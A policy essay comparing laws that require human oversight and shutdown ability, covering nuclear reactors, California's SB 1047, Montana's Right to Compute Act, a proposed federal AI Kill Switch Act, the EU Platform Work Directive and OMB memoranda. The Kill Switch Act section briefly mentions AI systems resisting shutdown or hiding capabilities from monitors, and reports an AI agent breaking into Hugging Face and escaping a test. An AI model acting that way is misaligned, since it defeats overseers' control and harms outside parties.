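Intentful's *Tech History* points out that automatic emergency braking has a few hundred milliseconds to work, less time than a driver needs to react. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, so a law that made it wait one second for the driver's approval would lose most of the benefit and might kill them. Similarly, under certain fault conditions, a nuclear reactor's control rods drop into the core without anyone's permission.

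Some invented numbers show how much the legal design matters. Suppose an automatic system misses 1 per cent of real emergencies and a human operator misses 20 per cent, and that their misses are independent. If either of them can stop the machine, only 0.2 per cent of emergencies get past both. If the machine stops only when both agree, 20.8 per cent do. In general, where *a* and *h* are the two miss rates, the shares are

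*a* × *h* if either can stop it, and *a* + *h* − *a* × *h* if both must agree.

The second arrangement is about a hundred times worse, although the operator and the equipment are the same. It is also worse than having no operator.

This is a good argument for letting a human trigger a stop but not delay one. Part 53 partly follows this pattern by requiring every plant to let its licensed operators shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they are stationed. One provision treats people and machines as substitutes. It allows a reactor to adjust its output to follow grid demand only if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately reject unsafe demands.

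Part 53 relies least on human operators at what it calls self-reliant-mitigation facilities. The company's accident analysis must show that these plants meet the safety criteria "without reliance upon human action," according to eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones there. Someone must still monitor the reactor continually and have the means to shut it down.

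The most likely reason to keep these operators at a plant that can stay safe without them is that the analysis could be wrong. People may be useful in an accident that nobody foresaw, even if they add nothing in the ones that engineers planned for. Part 53 also lets a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would obviously protect the public equally well. A licensed human must approve the departure.

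The case for removing the human is weaker when the automatic action is dangerous. Cars with automatic braking have sometimes braked when nothing was in the way. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft reacted to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and 346 people died. A pilot needs to be able to override such a system, however fast it is.

### California's "full shutdown"

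Shutting down an AI model is harder to define than shutting down a reactor, because thousands of copies of the model may be running while its developer trains the next version. California's legislature tried to define shutdown in 2024.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training and, where the developer controlled them, the model and all its derivatives, such as copies and modified versions.

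This limit matters because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. The limit was realistic, but it made the duty weakest for the models that are hardest to stop. The bill partly made up for this with a duty on companies that run very large computing clusters. If a customer was using enough computing power to train a model the bill covered, the company would have had to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

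The duties also did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal government contract. A developer carrying out a shutdown had to consider, "as appropriate", whether the shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill left each developer to describe in its own safety protocol the situations that call for a shutdown. The developer would have published a redacted version and shown the full text to the state's attorney general on request. This is a lighter check than the NRC's, because nobody would have had to approve the conditions before training began. Developers could have been fined only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, not for a missing shutdown capability alone, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an order.

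Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the shutdown clause itself, and he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

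This objection to the shutdown clause is half right. A small model that controls a dam needs an off switch more than a large one that writes birthday poems. But the large model might also help someone attack the dam, and its developer cannot know in advance which customer will try. It makes sense to base the duty on use for the dam's software and on capability for the large model, and California could have imposed both.

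### Montana's missing clause

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, applied to any AI system that controlled critical infrastructure, even in part. The organisation using the system had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It also needed a fallback to keep the facility running without the AI, and had to review and test its plans every year.

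The legislature removed all of this. Under the enacted version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the organisation only has to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, after deploying the system. The same wording appears in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) confirms that an amendment removed the shutdown duty before the governor signed the Act on 16 April 2025, although the summary in LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) still describes the measure as "requiring shutdowns".

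Suppose the AI at a Montana waterworks starts opening the wrong valves. The original bill would have given the staff a way to take over and a tested plan for running the plant by hand, but under the Act they might have only a document.

The Act's duty may not even apply to the waterworks. The Act covers only "critical" AI, defined as a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and it never defines a consequential decision. Bills against algorithmic discrimination generally use the phrase for decisions about someone's job, home or loan. Four of the Act's exceptions also closely match those in Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks. The drafters seem to have taken language meant for machines that judge people and applied it to machines that run pumps. A court could still decide that opening a valve is consequential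 in the ordinary sense.

The amendment may also make it harder to bring the shutdown duty back. The Act's main purpose is to protect a right to own and use computers, and any state restriction must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI and return infrastructure to human control as one such interest. The enacted text instead lists the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still defend a shutdown rule, but it would have to show that the interest is compelling, which the original bill had already declared. New Hampshire considered its own Right to Compute Act in 2026, but it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

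### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal proposal of 2026 on shutdown was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that developers of the most powerful models currently have no duty to maintain a working ability to intervene. It adds that the Department of Commerce had to use an export law, awkwardly, to shut down two of Anthropic's models.

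The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system's output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

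The department could order a company to act once a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended conduct that killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage would qualify. So would a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down or hiding a capability from its monitors, so the government would not have to wait for deaths. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day. Only the company would have a right to be heard, and its users would just get a notice, where practicable.

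The bill may not cover the incident that Lieu's office says it addresses. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that covered incidents exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped. Even then, the bill would be hard to apply to a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. California's bill was better on this point because its duty began before training.

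At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### When stopping does harm

An obvious objection to shutdown duties is that people come to depend on machines, so switching off a model that helps to run hospitals and power stations could do more damage than the fault that prompted it. A reactor can also remain dangerous after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed, but their fuel kept producing heat. The tsunami knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

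The AI Act's requirement of a halt "in a safe state" answers much of this objection, because cutting the power is not enough to meet it. A train is usually in a safe state when it is standing still with the brakes on. A reactor must be both shut down and cooled by working systems, so Part 53 requires displays that show the status of the cooling systems.

An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, though, and neither can a hospital that has thrown away its paper procedures. In such cases someone has to create the safe state beforehand by preparing another way to carry on. This also affects how readily people will press the button. Stopping is worthwhile only if

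*p* × *H* > *S*,

where *p* is the chance that the system will cause a disaster, *H* is the harm the disaster would do, and *S* is the harm done by stopping. Suppose that *H* is $1 billion. If stopping costs $50 million, the operator should wait until the chance of disaster passes 5 per cent. If a good backup cuts that cost to $5 million, she should stop at half of 1 per cent.

By this standard, the American AI proposals are uneven. California's bill required developers to consider disruption but not to prepare for it, and the Kill Switch Act leaves backups to the department's discretion. Montana's original bill was the best because it required a tested way of running the facility without AI. But it did not address whether the staff could still do the work after years of leaving it to software. The NRC's minimum number of shifts deals with a version of this problem.

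### The seven questions

For both laws in the table, every answer fits the safety rationale. A better design can reduce a reactor's reliance on its operators, which would make little sense if the operators were there to respect someone's dignity. Montana's Act is not in the table because the only task it gives humans is writing a policy.

| Question | Reactors under Part 53 | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
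|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | Operating a commercial reactor | Offering others a costly, high-earning AI system |
| Who can enforce it? | The NRC | The Department of Homeland Security, or the Attorney General in court |
| When does the human act? | Continually, while the reactor runs | When a risk appears, or when the government orders it after an incident |
| What must the human be able to do? | Monitor the plant and shut it down at once | Cut off users, stop the system's output and shut it down |
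| Can the person affected waive it? | No | No |
| Would a more accurate machine end it? | It can end reliance on human action in accidents, but not the duty to monitor | No |
| What remedy follows a breach? | Orders, fines or loss of the licence | Fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

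## The EU Platform Work Directive: system oversight and individual review side by side

Unlike software that runs a reactor, software that manages couriers and drivers is used to make decisions about thousands of people every day. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The companies use algorithms to assign jobs, set pay and remove workers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires member states to regulate these systems through two separate sets of duties. Article 10 makes platforms oversee their systems as a whole, and Article 11 lets workers question individual decisions about them. The AI Act leaves most individual claims to other laws, so the directive is a better test of whether one law can keep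 system oversight and individual review separate.

### Overseeing the system

Article 10 requires a platform to oversee how the decisions that its software takes or supports affect the people who work through it. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate those effects, including effects on working conditions and equal treatment. It must involve workers' representatives, such as union officials or elected colleagues, in the evaluation and send them the results. Individual workers and public authorities can request the results.

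An evaluation like this can reveal problems that are hard to see in a single file. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A reviewer who opened one rider's file might have seen only an accurate record of a missed shift, but the riders' representatives would have known about the strike.

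Customer ratings raise a similar problem. Suppose a platform suspends couriers whose average rating falls below 4.5, and this removes 20 in every 1,000 couriers born in the country and 60 in every 1,000 born abroad. The ratings are genuine, so reviewing individual cases would find nothing to correct. Only comparing the two groups suggests that customers may be prejudiced. Article 7 makes that comparison harder because it forbids platforms to use their automated systems to infer someone's ethnic origin or migration status. Workers' representatives could help by asking their members for this information.

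Article 10 also requires platforms to have enough staff for this work, with the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or punish these staff for doing the work. The AI Act gives overseers no such protection. An overseer may be reluctant to intervene if every override counts against her at her appraisal.

The directive does not define "sufficient human resources". A platform that checks 1,000 flagged accounts a day would need about 31 people on eight-hour shifts if each check took 15 minutes, but only about two if each took one minute.

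If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, it must take the steps necessary to prevent more such decisions, including changing or abandoning the system where appropriate. But the platform runs the evaluation itself, and a fault that appears just after one evaluation could last almost two years if nobody catches it during day-to-day oversight.

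### Closing an account

Under the final paragraph of Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's contract or account, or to cause them equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". This rule requires a human to decide before the action takes effect, and it is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exceptions for contracts, consent or other laws. According to the recitals, platforms should not rely on consent to process workers' data at all, since people who depend on a platform for income often cannot freely refuse.

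The rule also applies to temporary suspensions, and this could be dangerous. If a passenger reports that a driver has attacked her, blocking him at once makes other passengers safer, but the directive makes no exception for emergencies. A platform would need someone on duty all night who could act within minutes. It might be better to allow an automatic block that lapses unless a human confirms it within an hour. The objection is weaker for suspected fraud, where a short delay usually costs only money.

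It is less clear when the rule applies to pay and the allocation of rides. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective action described by Rechtspraak, a foundation argues that automating pay and ride allocation breaches Article 22. The directive's recitals treat limits on access to assignments as a restriction of the account, so a human may have to decide before a platform stops offering someone work. A small cut in fares probably would not require a human decision. This is sensible, because nobody could approve every fare by hand, but a driver whose fares keep falling may end up as badly off as one whose account is suspended.

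### Explanation and review

Article 11 gives workers several rights after an automated system has taken or supported a decision:

- **An explanation**, spoken or written, without undue delay.
- **A contact person** with whom to discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons.
- **Written reasons** for serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, no later than the day the decision takes effect.
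- **A review** on request, with a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks.
- **Correction** of a decision that infringes the worker's rights, or adequate compensation for the damage if correction is impossible.

Some evidence suggests that reviews would help. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. These are workers' own accounts from outside the EU, so the European figures may be quite different.

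The contact person must have the authority to do her job, but that job is only to discuss and clarify the decision. She could therefore sympathise with a driver but be unable to help him. The right to a review partly solves this, since the driver can use what she tells him to challenge the decision. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its text requires only that "the digital labour platform" review the decision. Courts will probably give weight to the heading, but nothing in the article stops the person who closed the driver's account from reviewing her own decision.

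The deadline for correcting a mistake can pass before the platform has to reply to the worker, because the two weeks for correction run from the original decision and the two weeks for a reply run from the worker's request. If a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and he asks for a review on 10 March, it must correct any mistake by 15 March but has until 24 March to reply. This may be a drafting error, as the recitals refer only to correction "without undue delay". But if courts enforce the correction deadline strictly, platforms will have a good reason to check before they suspend anyone.

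Article 11 also excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on review. Article 10 has no such exclusion, so they should still be covered by its rule that only a human can decide to close their accounts.

### The risk team in Cracow

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked rulings, one on the Uber drivers accused of fraud and the others on further claims against Uber and against Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then took part in the decision. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the two had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone, and a lower court had accepted this as human intervention in 2021.

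The appeal court, however, found the work of the Cracow-based risk team little more than symbolic, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. Nobody had spoken to the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after an initial block and taken the conversation into account in its final decision.

That last point goes beyond the regulators' usual test of authority and competence. The court seems to have treated a conversation with the driver as evidence that a person had really made a decision. This is reasonable even on the safety view, because a driver accused of taking a needless detour may be the only person who knows the road was closed.

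The drivers had gone to court mainly to learn how the companies' systems set fares, matched them with passengers and scored them for fraud. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court granted most of their requests but refused one driver's. The court held that the companies could not use trade secrets to withhold everything, but also that the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic covers only decisions that are solely automated. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision.

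The drivers won their case but did not get their information quickly. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The directive would not help the London drivers who brought the claims, because it applies only to work in the EU. If the same thing happened to a driver in Lisbon after Portugal had put the directive into law, she would receive written reasons by the day she lost her account, have someone to discuss them with, and get a reply to her objection within two weeks. She could demand an explanation without first proving that the decision was solely automated. Workers' representatives could also use the two-yearly evaluation to ask how often the Cracow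 team rejected the software's suspicions, which would help show whether the team's checks were symbolic.

The directive would not require the team to hear the driver before closing her account. The contact person would listen only afterwards, and might have no power to change anything. The driver could therefore receive everything the directive promises and still feel that nobody had heard her case.

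In 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. According to a news report on Euronext, it denies having automated permanent deactivations and described the temporary suspensions as usually brief. The directive deals with these facts more simply, because it requires a human decision for any suspension, however brief.

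### Whether separation works

The two articles distinguish the system from the individual more clearly than they distinguish safety from dignity. The rule on closing accounts appears in the article on oversight, but the recitals justify it by the serious impact on the person concerned and build on the GDPR's safeguards for individuals. This placement creates a practical problem, because Article 10's training and authority requirements and its protection from reprisal apply to staff responsible for "oversight and evaluation". It is unclear whether they cover an employee who decides on closures, so an employee who refuses to close an account may have no special protection.

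Besides catching errors, the collective evaluation gives workers a way to be heard. Suppose a platform's rule is that couriers who miss three shifts lose their priority. A courier who was ill may get nowhere by explaining this to someone who has to apply the rule, but her representative can object to the rule itself. For couriers who share the same complaint, this may be worth more than separate conversations. It does little for someone with an unusual problem, who still needs individual review under Article 11.

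The directive gives self-employed workers fewer rights in the evaluation. Their representatives may see the results that concern personal data, but the directive does not give them a role in the evaluation itself. This could matter a great deal for Uber drivers in the Netherlands, where an appeal court declined in January 2026 to treat them all as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026).

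Individual complaints can also change the system. When a decision infringes a worker's rights, Article 11 requires the platform to prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it. This partly addresses Huq's worry that correcting errors one at a time delays fixing the system that produces them. Workers were already trying something similar under the GDPR. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* treats the Uber and Ola cases as part of a wider campaign in which drivers used individual data rights to challenge the companies' power.

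Article 12 concerns safety in the everyday sense. Platforms must assess whether their systems could cause accidents, stress or strain, take preventive measures, and avoid putting undue pressure on workers. Drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings. A platform can fix this by no longer counting refusals in ratings, without anyone reviewing individual decisions. Article 12 protects only employees, although self-employed couriers face the same risk of traffic accidents.

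Even so, putting the duties in separate articles is useful because a platform cannot argue that its oversight team makes a contact person unnecessary, or that providing a contact person excuses it from evaluating the system. The AI Act and the GDPR leave more room for such arguments. The directive's main weakness is that it does not connect the duties well enough. Requiring platforms to hear a worker before closing her account, except in an emergency, would do much to fix that.

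### Four states on time

A member state could add that duty itself, because the directive sets only minimum standards, but most states have yet to pass even those. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had introduced parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight states, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

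Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws. The directive forbids states from using it to justify lowering protection. But until a state passes a law implementing the directive, a driver there generally cannot enforce it against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR.

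### The seven questions

The rule on human decisions resembles a dignitary right in most respects, but the worker cannot waive it. This is probably because workers have little bargaining power, and a platform could otherwise make every new driver sign the right away. The remedy may suit dignity better than the GDPR's does. If software closes the account of a driver who did commit fraud, he could argue that this infringed his right to a human decision. He could also argue that Article 11 obliges the platform to correct the infringement by having a person decide again, even though that person might well reach the same result.

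| Question | Oversight and evaluation (Article 10) | Human decision (Article 10) | Explanation and review (Article 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | Using automated systems to manage workers | Suspending or closing an account, or doing equivalent harm | A decision that software took or supported |
| Who can enforce it? | Regulators and workers' representatives | The worker, her representatives or a regulator | The worker, her representatives or a regulator |
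| When does the human act? | Continually, with an evaluation at least every two years | Before the decision takes effect | Mostly afterwards |
| What must the human be able to do? | Assess the system's effects and override its decisions | Make the decision | Explain, discuss and reconsider |
| Can the person waive it? | No | No | She can choose not to ask for a review |
| Would a more accurate machine end it? | No | No | No |
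| What remedy follows a breach? | Changing or ending the system, and fines | Redress and fines, perhaps a fresh decision | Correction or compensation, and fines |
| Closer to | Safety, with a collective voice | Dignity | Both |

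## US federal agencies: separate rules for rights and safety, later merged

For about a year, the US government used one label for AI systems that threatened people's rights and another for those that threatened safety. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how federal agencies are run, created the labels in March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10. In April 2025, it replaced them with a single label in memorandum M-25-21. Neither memorandum's safeguards bind the intelligence agencies.

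### The two labels

Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the definitions in M-24-10 as OMB's director.

- **Rights-impacting AI** produces output that is "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific individual or entity. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on that party's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to essential services. Examples include software that predicts reoffending, screens tenants, sifts job applicants or decides who can have benefits.
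- **Safety-impacting AI** produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Examples include software that controls dams, power grids, nuclear reactors or vehicles.

These definitions roughly match the contrast between the loan applicant and the power grid. A rights-impacting system involves a decision about a particular person or entity, while a safety-impacting system may pose a danger that isn't directed at anyone in particular. But "entity" includes companies, which have no dignity to protect, so the rights-impacting category was never based on dignity alone.

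The labels could also overlap. M-24-10 listed the uses presumed to fall under each label, and both lists had an identical entry on diagnosis, treatment and other medical uses. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted facial recognition as safety-impacting, although M-24-10 put many forms of biometric identification on the rights list.

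### What agencies had to do

For both kinds of AI, agencies had to:

- assess the system's purpose, benefits, risks and data before using it;
- test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it;
- monitor it, review its risks at least once a year and reduce any new ones;
- train its operators, including against automation bias;
- identify decisions it could not make without extra human oversight, and provide a fail-safe where a human could not intervene in time;
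- explain to the public in plain language what it did.

For rights-impacting AI, they also had to:

- look for discrimination and reduce it, before and during use;
- consult the communities it affected;
- notify people when its use led to an adverse decision about them;
- offer timely human consideration, and perhaps a remedy, to people who contested the result;
- let people opt out in favour of a human, where practicable.

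The last three duties benefit particular individuals, and they fit the dignitary rationale well. Human consideration is a form of human review after the decision. The opt-out is more unusual, because it provides a human decision from the start, but only to people who want one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) gave the example of airport travellers, who could decline facial recognition without losing their place in line. Such travellers presumably want privacy more than a hearing, so dignity is not the only reason to offer a human alternative.

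Testing for discrimination is a safety duty in the broad sense, since it checks for harmful errors across many cases. Consultation could serve either dignity or safety.

M-24-10 required human oversight for both rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI because a person who catches errors is useful whether the error would evict a tenant or open a floodgate. The memo therefore applied the safety rationale to both categories, and added duties to protect dignity where a system was used to make decisions about people. This design is sensible and clearer than the EU AI Act's.

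Two clauses blurred the distinction between rights and safety. An agency that could not offer an appeal had to create "appropriate alternative mechanisms for human oversight of the AI", so a claimant could get someone to monitor the system instead of someone to hear her case. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. Huq would probably welcome the fairness exception, but it made the opt-out a weak right, because people could lose it whenever the AI was fairer than a human.

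Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply with M-24-10, which OMB rescinded on 3 April 2025. The duty to offer a human alternative was therefore fully in force for about four months.

### One label for everything

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) replaced the separate rights and safety labels with "high-impact AI". The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six areas. Three come from the old rights label: civil rights and privacy, access to things like housing and jobs, and access to critical government services. The other three are health and safety, critical infrastructure or public safety, and strategic assets.

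All high-impact uses carry the same duties, three of which concern human involvement:

- **Oversight** must be "suitable for high-impact use cases". Agencies no longer have to identify the decisions that AI may not make alone.
- **A fail-safe** must minimise the risk of significant harm, when this is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices.
- **Appeals** must give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to contest negative effects, "when appropriate".

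The merger formally extended appeals to safety uses, which had none under M-24-10. In theory, a driver could ask for human review after traffic software closed her road, though few agencies are likely to consider that appropriate.

The merged rules dropped the duty to notify people of adverse decisions. They also dropped the general opt-out, although people should still be able to opt out of pilot programmes when possible. An option for the public to submit feedback replaced consultation with affected communities. Removing the notice also weakens the appeal process. Other laws often require an agency to tell someone that it has refused her claim, but if she never learns that software was involved, she has less reason to ask a human to check what it did.

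M-25-21 retains one trace of the dignitary rationale. Like M-24-10, it lists the use of AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible as a source of risk. M-24-10 gave such expectations some force through the opt-out, but M-25-21 attaches no specific duty to them.

### A claim flagged as fraud

Suppose an agency's software checks 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. It flags 180 of the fraudulent claims (90 per cent) and 490 of the honest ones (5 per cent), so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags are honest. One of them shares a bank account with her sister, who also claims benefits, and she could explain this in a sentence.

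M-24-10 presumed that this software was rights-impacting. The agency had to check whether the software wrongly flagged some groups more than others, and to decide where it needed extra human oversight. If using the software led the agency to stop the woman's payments, the agency had to tell her, explain how to contact it and give details of any right to appeal. It could delay this notice during an active investigation. Where practicable, it also had to have a human consider her objection.

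She could not opt out, because M-24-10 exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) explains only that an opt-out may not be appropriate in such cases. The likely reason is that dishonest claimants would choose whichever check was easier to fool. That is a good reason to use software to look for fraud, but a weaker reason to let it stop payments, since a human could make that decision after the software flagged a claim.

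M-25-21 presumes that the same software is high-impact. The agency must still test and oversee the software and offer human review when appropriate, but the memorandum no longer requires the agency to notify her.

The agency could also argue that a caseworker looks into every flag, so the flag is not a "principal basis" for stopping payments and the software is not high-impact. If that argument succeeds, the woman loses the memorandum's right of review and the agency no longer has to test whether its caseworkers catch mistakes. Michigan's fraud accusations were often wrong even after human review, which is a reason to be wary of this argument.

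The argument was also available under M-24-10, because its definitions used the same phrase. But M-24-10 presumed that a listed use was covered if it would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Only the chief AI officer could overturn the presumption, and only after a documented risk assessment. The officer then had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, the presumption applies only if the output is a principal basis for the decision, and another official can overturn it by sending the chief AI officer written documentation.

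### The 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the new practices or stop using the AI. Their public inventories give a rough picture of how the labels changed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in 2025, about 12 per cent of the total, compared with 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024, about 17 per cent. Among the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept a label that required safeguards and 32 lost it. For more than half of those 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

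Entries for over 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell from a blank entry whether a safeguard is missing or just unreported.

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from operation. The Department of Energy relabelled two Copilot tools as not high-impact. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

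Almost no agency used a waiver, but this offers limited reassurance because waivers require a risk assessment and yearly recertification, and it is easier to relabel a system as not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found 110 uses that agencies had classed as presumed high-impact "but determined not". FedScoop also reports that DHS used similar reasoning for a Palantir tool called ELITE, arguing that it produced only standardised address data.

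DHS did not update its inventory until July, as FedScoop reported in *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. DHS moved a licence-plate tool that had been in operation since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a system from the safeguards. It also marked an appeal process as "not applicable" for an airport screening tool, although a critic quoted by FedScoop thought the tool could lead to someone being detained. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

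The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact AI uses. In September, its inspector general said the agency needed better classifications for such uses, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

Staffing is another difficulty. Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture considers keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts. M-25-21 requires suitable oversight but sets no minimum number of people to provide it.

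### Was one category a mistake?

The practical case for merging the labels is good. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* notes that a single category simplifies agencies' internal assessments. In a White House announcement (2025), an official blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated procurement. Software that diagnoses patients can threaten both their health and their access to care, so an agency gains little by debating which label fits. Even in 2024, OMB described both labels as covering uses above one presumptive "high-risk" threshold.

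Simplicity is a reason for having one label, but it doesn't justify removing the entitlements to notice and a human alternative. OMB could have kept them under one label by requiring them whenever a high-impact system was used to make a decision about a particular person. The new appeals duty already works roughly like this, since it applies to "individuals affected by AI-enabled decisions" and has no obvious use where nobody is affected individually.

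The stronger objection concerns the "principal basis" test, which determines whether any of the safeguards apply. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM's reasoning, as explained in Alder (2026), *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, is that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, her review is the justification for the decision.

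This is a reasonable answer to someone who asks whether a human judged her, but a poor one to someone who asks whether the software is safe to rely on. An official may read an AI summary of a job application carefully and never discover that it omitted the applicant's best qualification. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told Alder that a tool can have a significant effect on an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

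Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact even when humans oversee the decision. OPM's approach is circular in the same way as the exemption in Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act, though it does not directly contradict M-25-21.

### The seven questions

| Question | M-24-10: duties for both labels | M-24-10: extra individual entitlements | M-25-21: high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | A serious effect on rights or a potential effect on safety | A serious decision about a specific person or entity | A significant effect on rights or safety |
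| Who can enforce it? | OMB and the agency itself | OMB and the agency itself | OMB and the agency itself |
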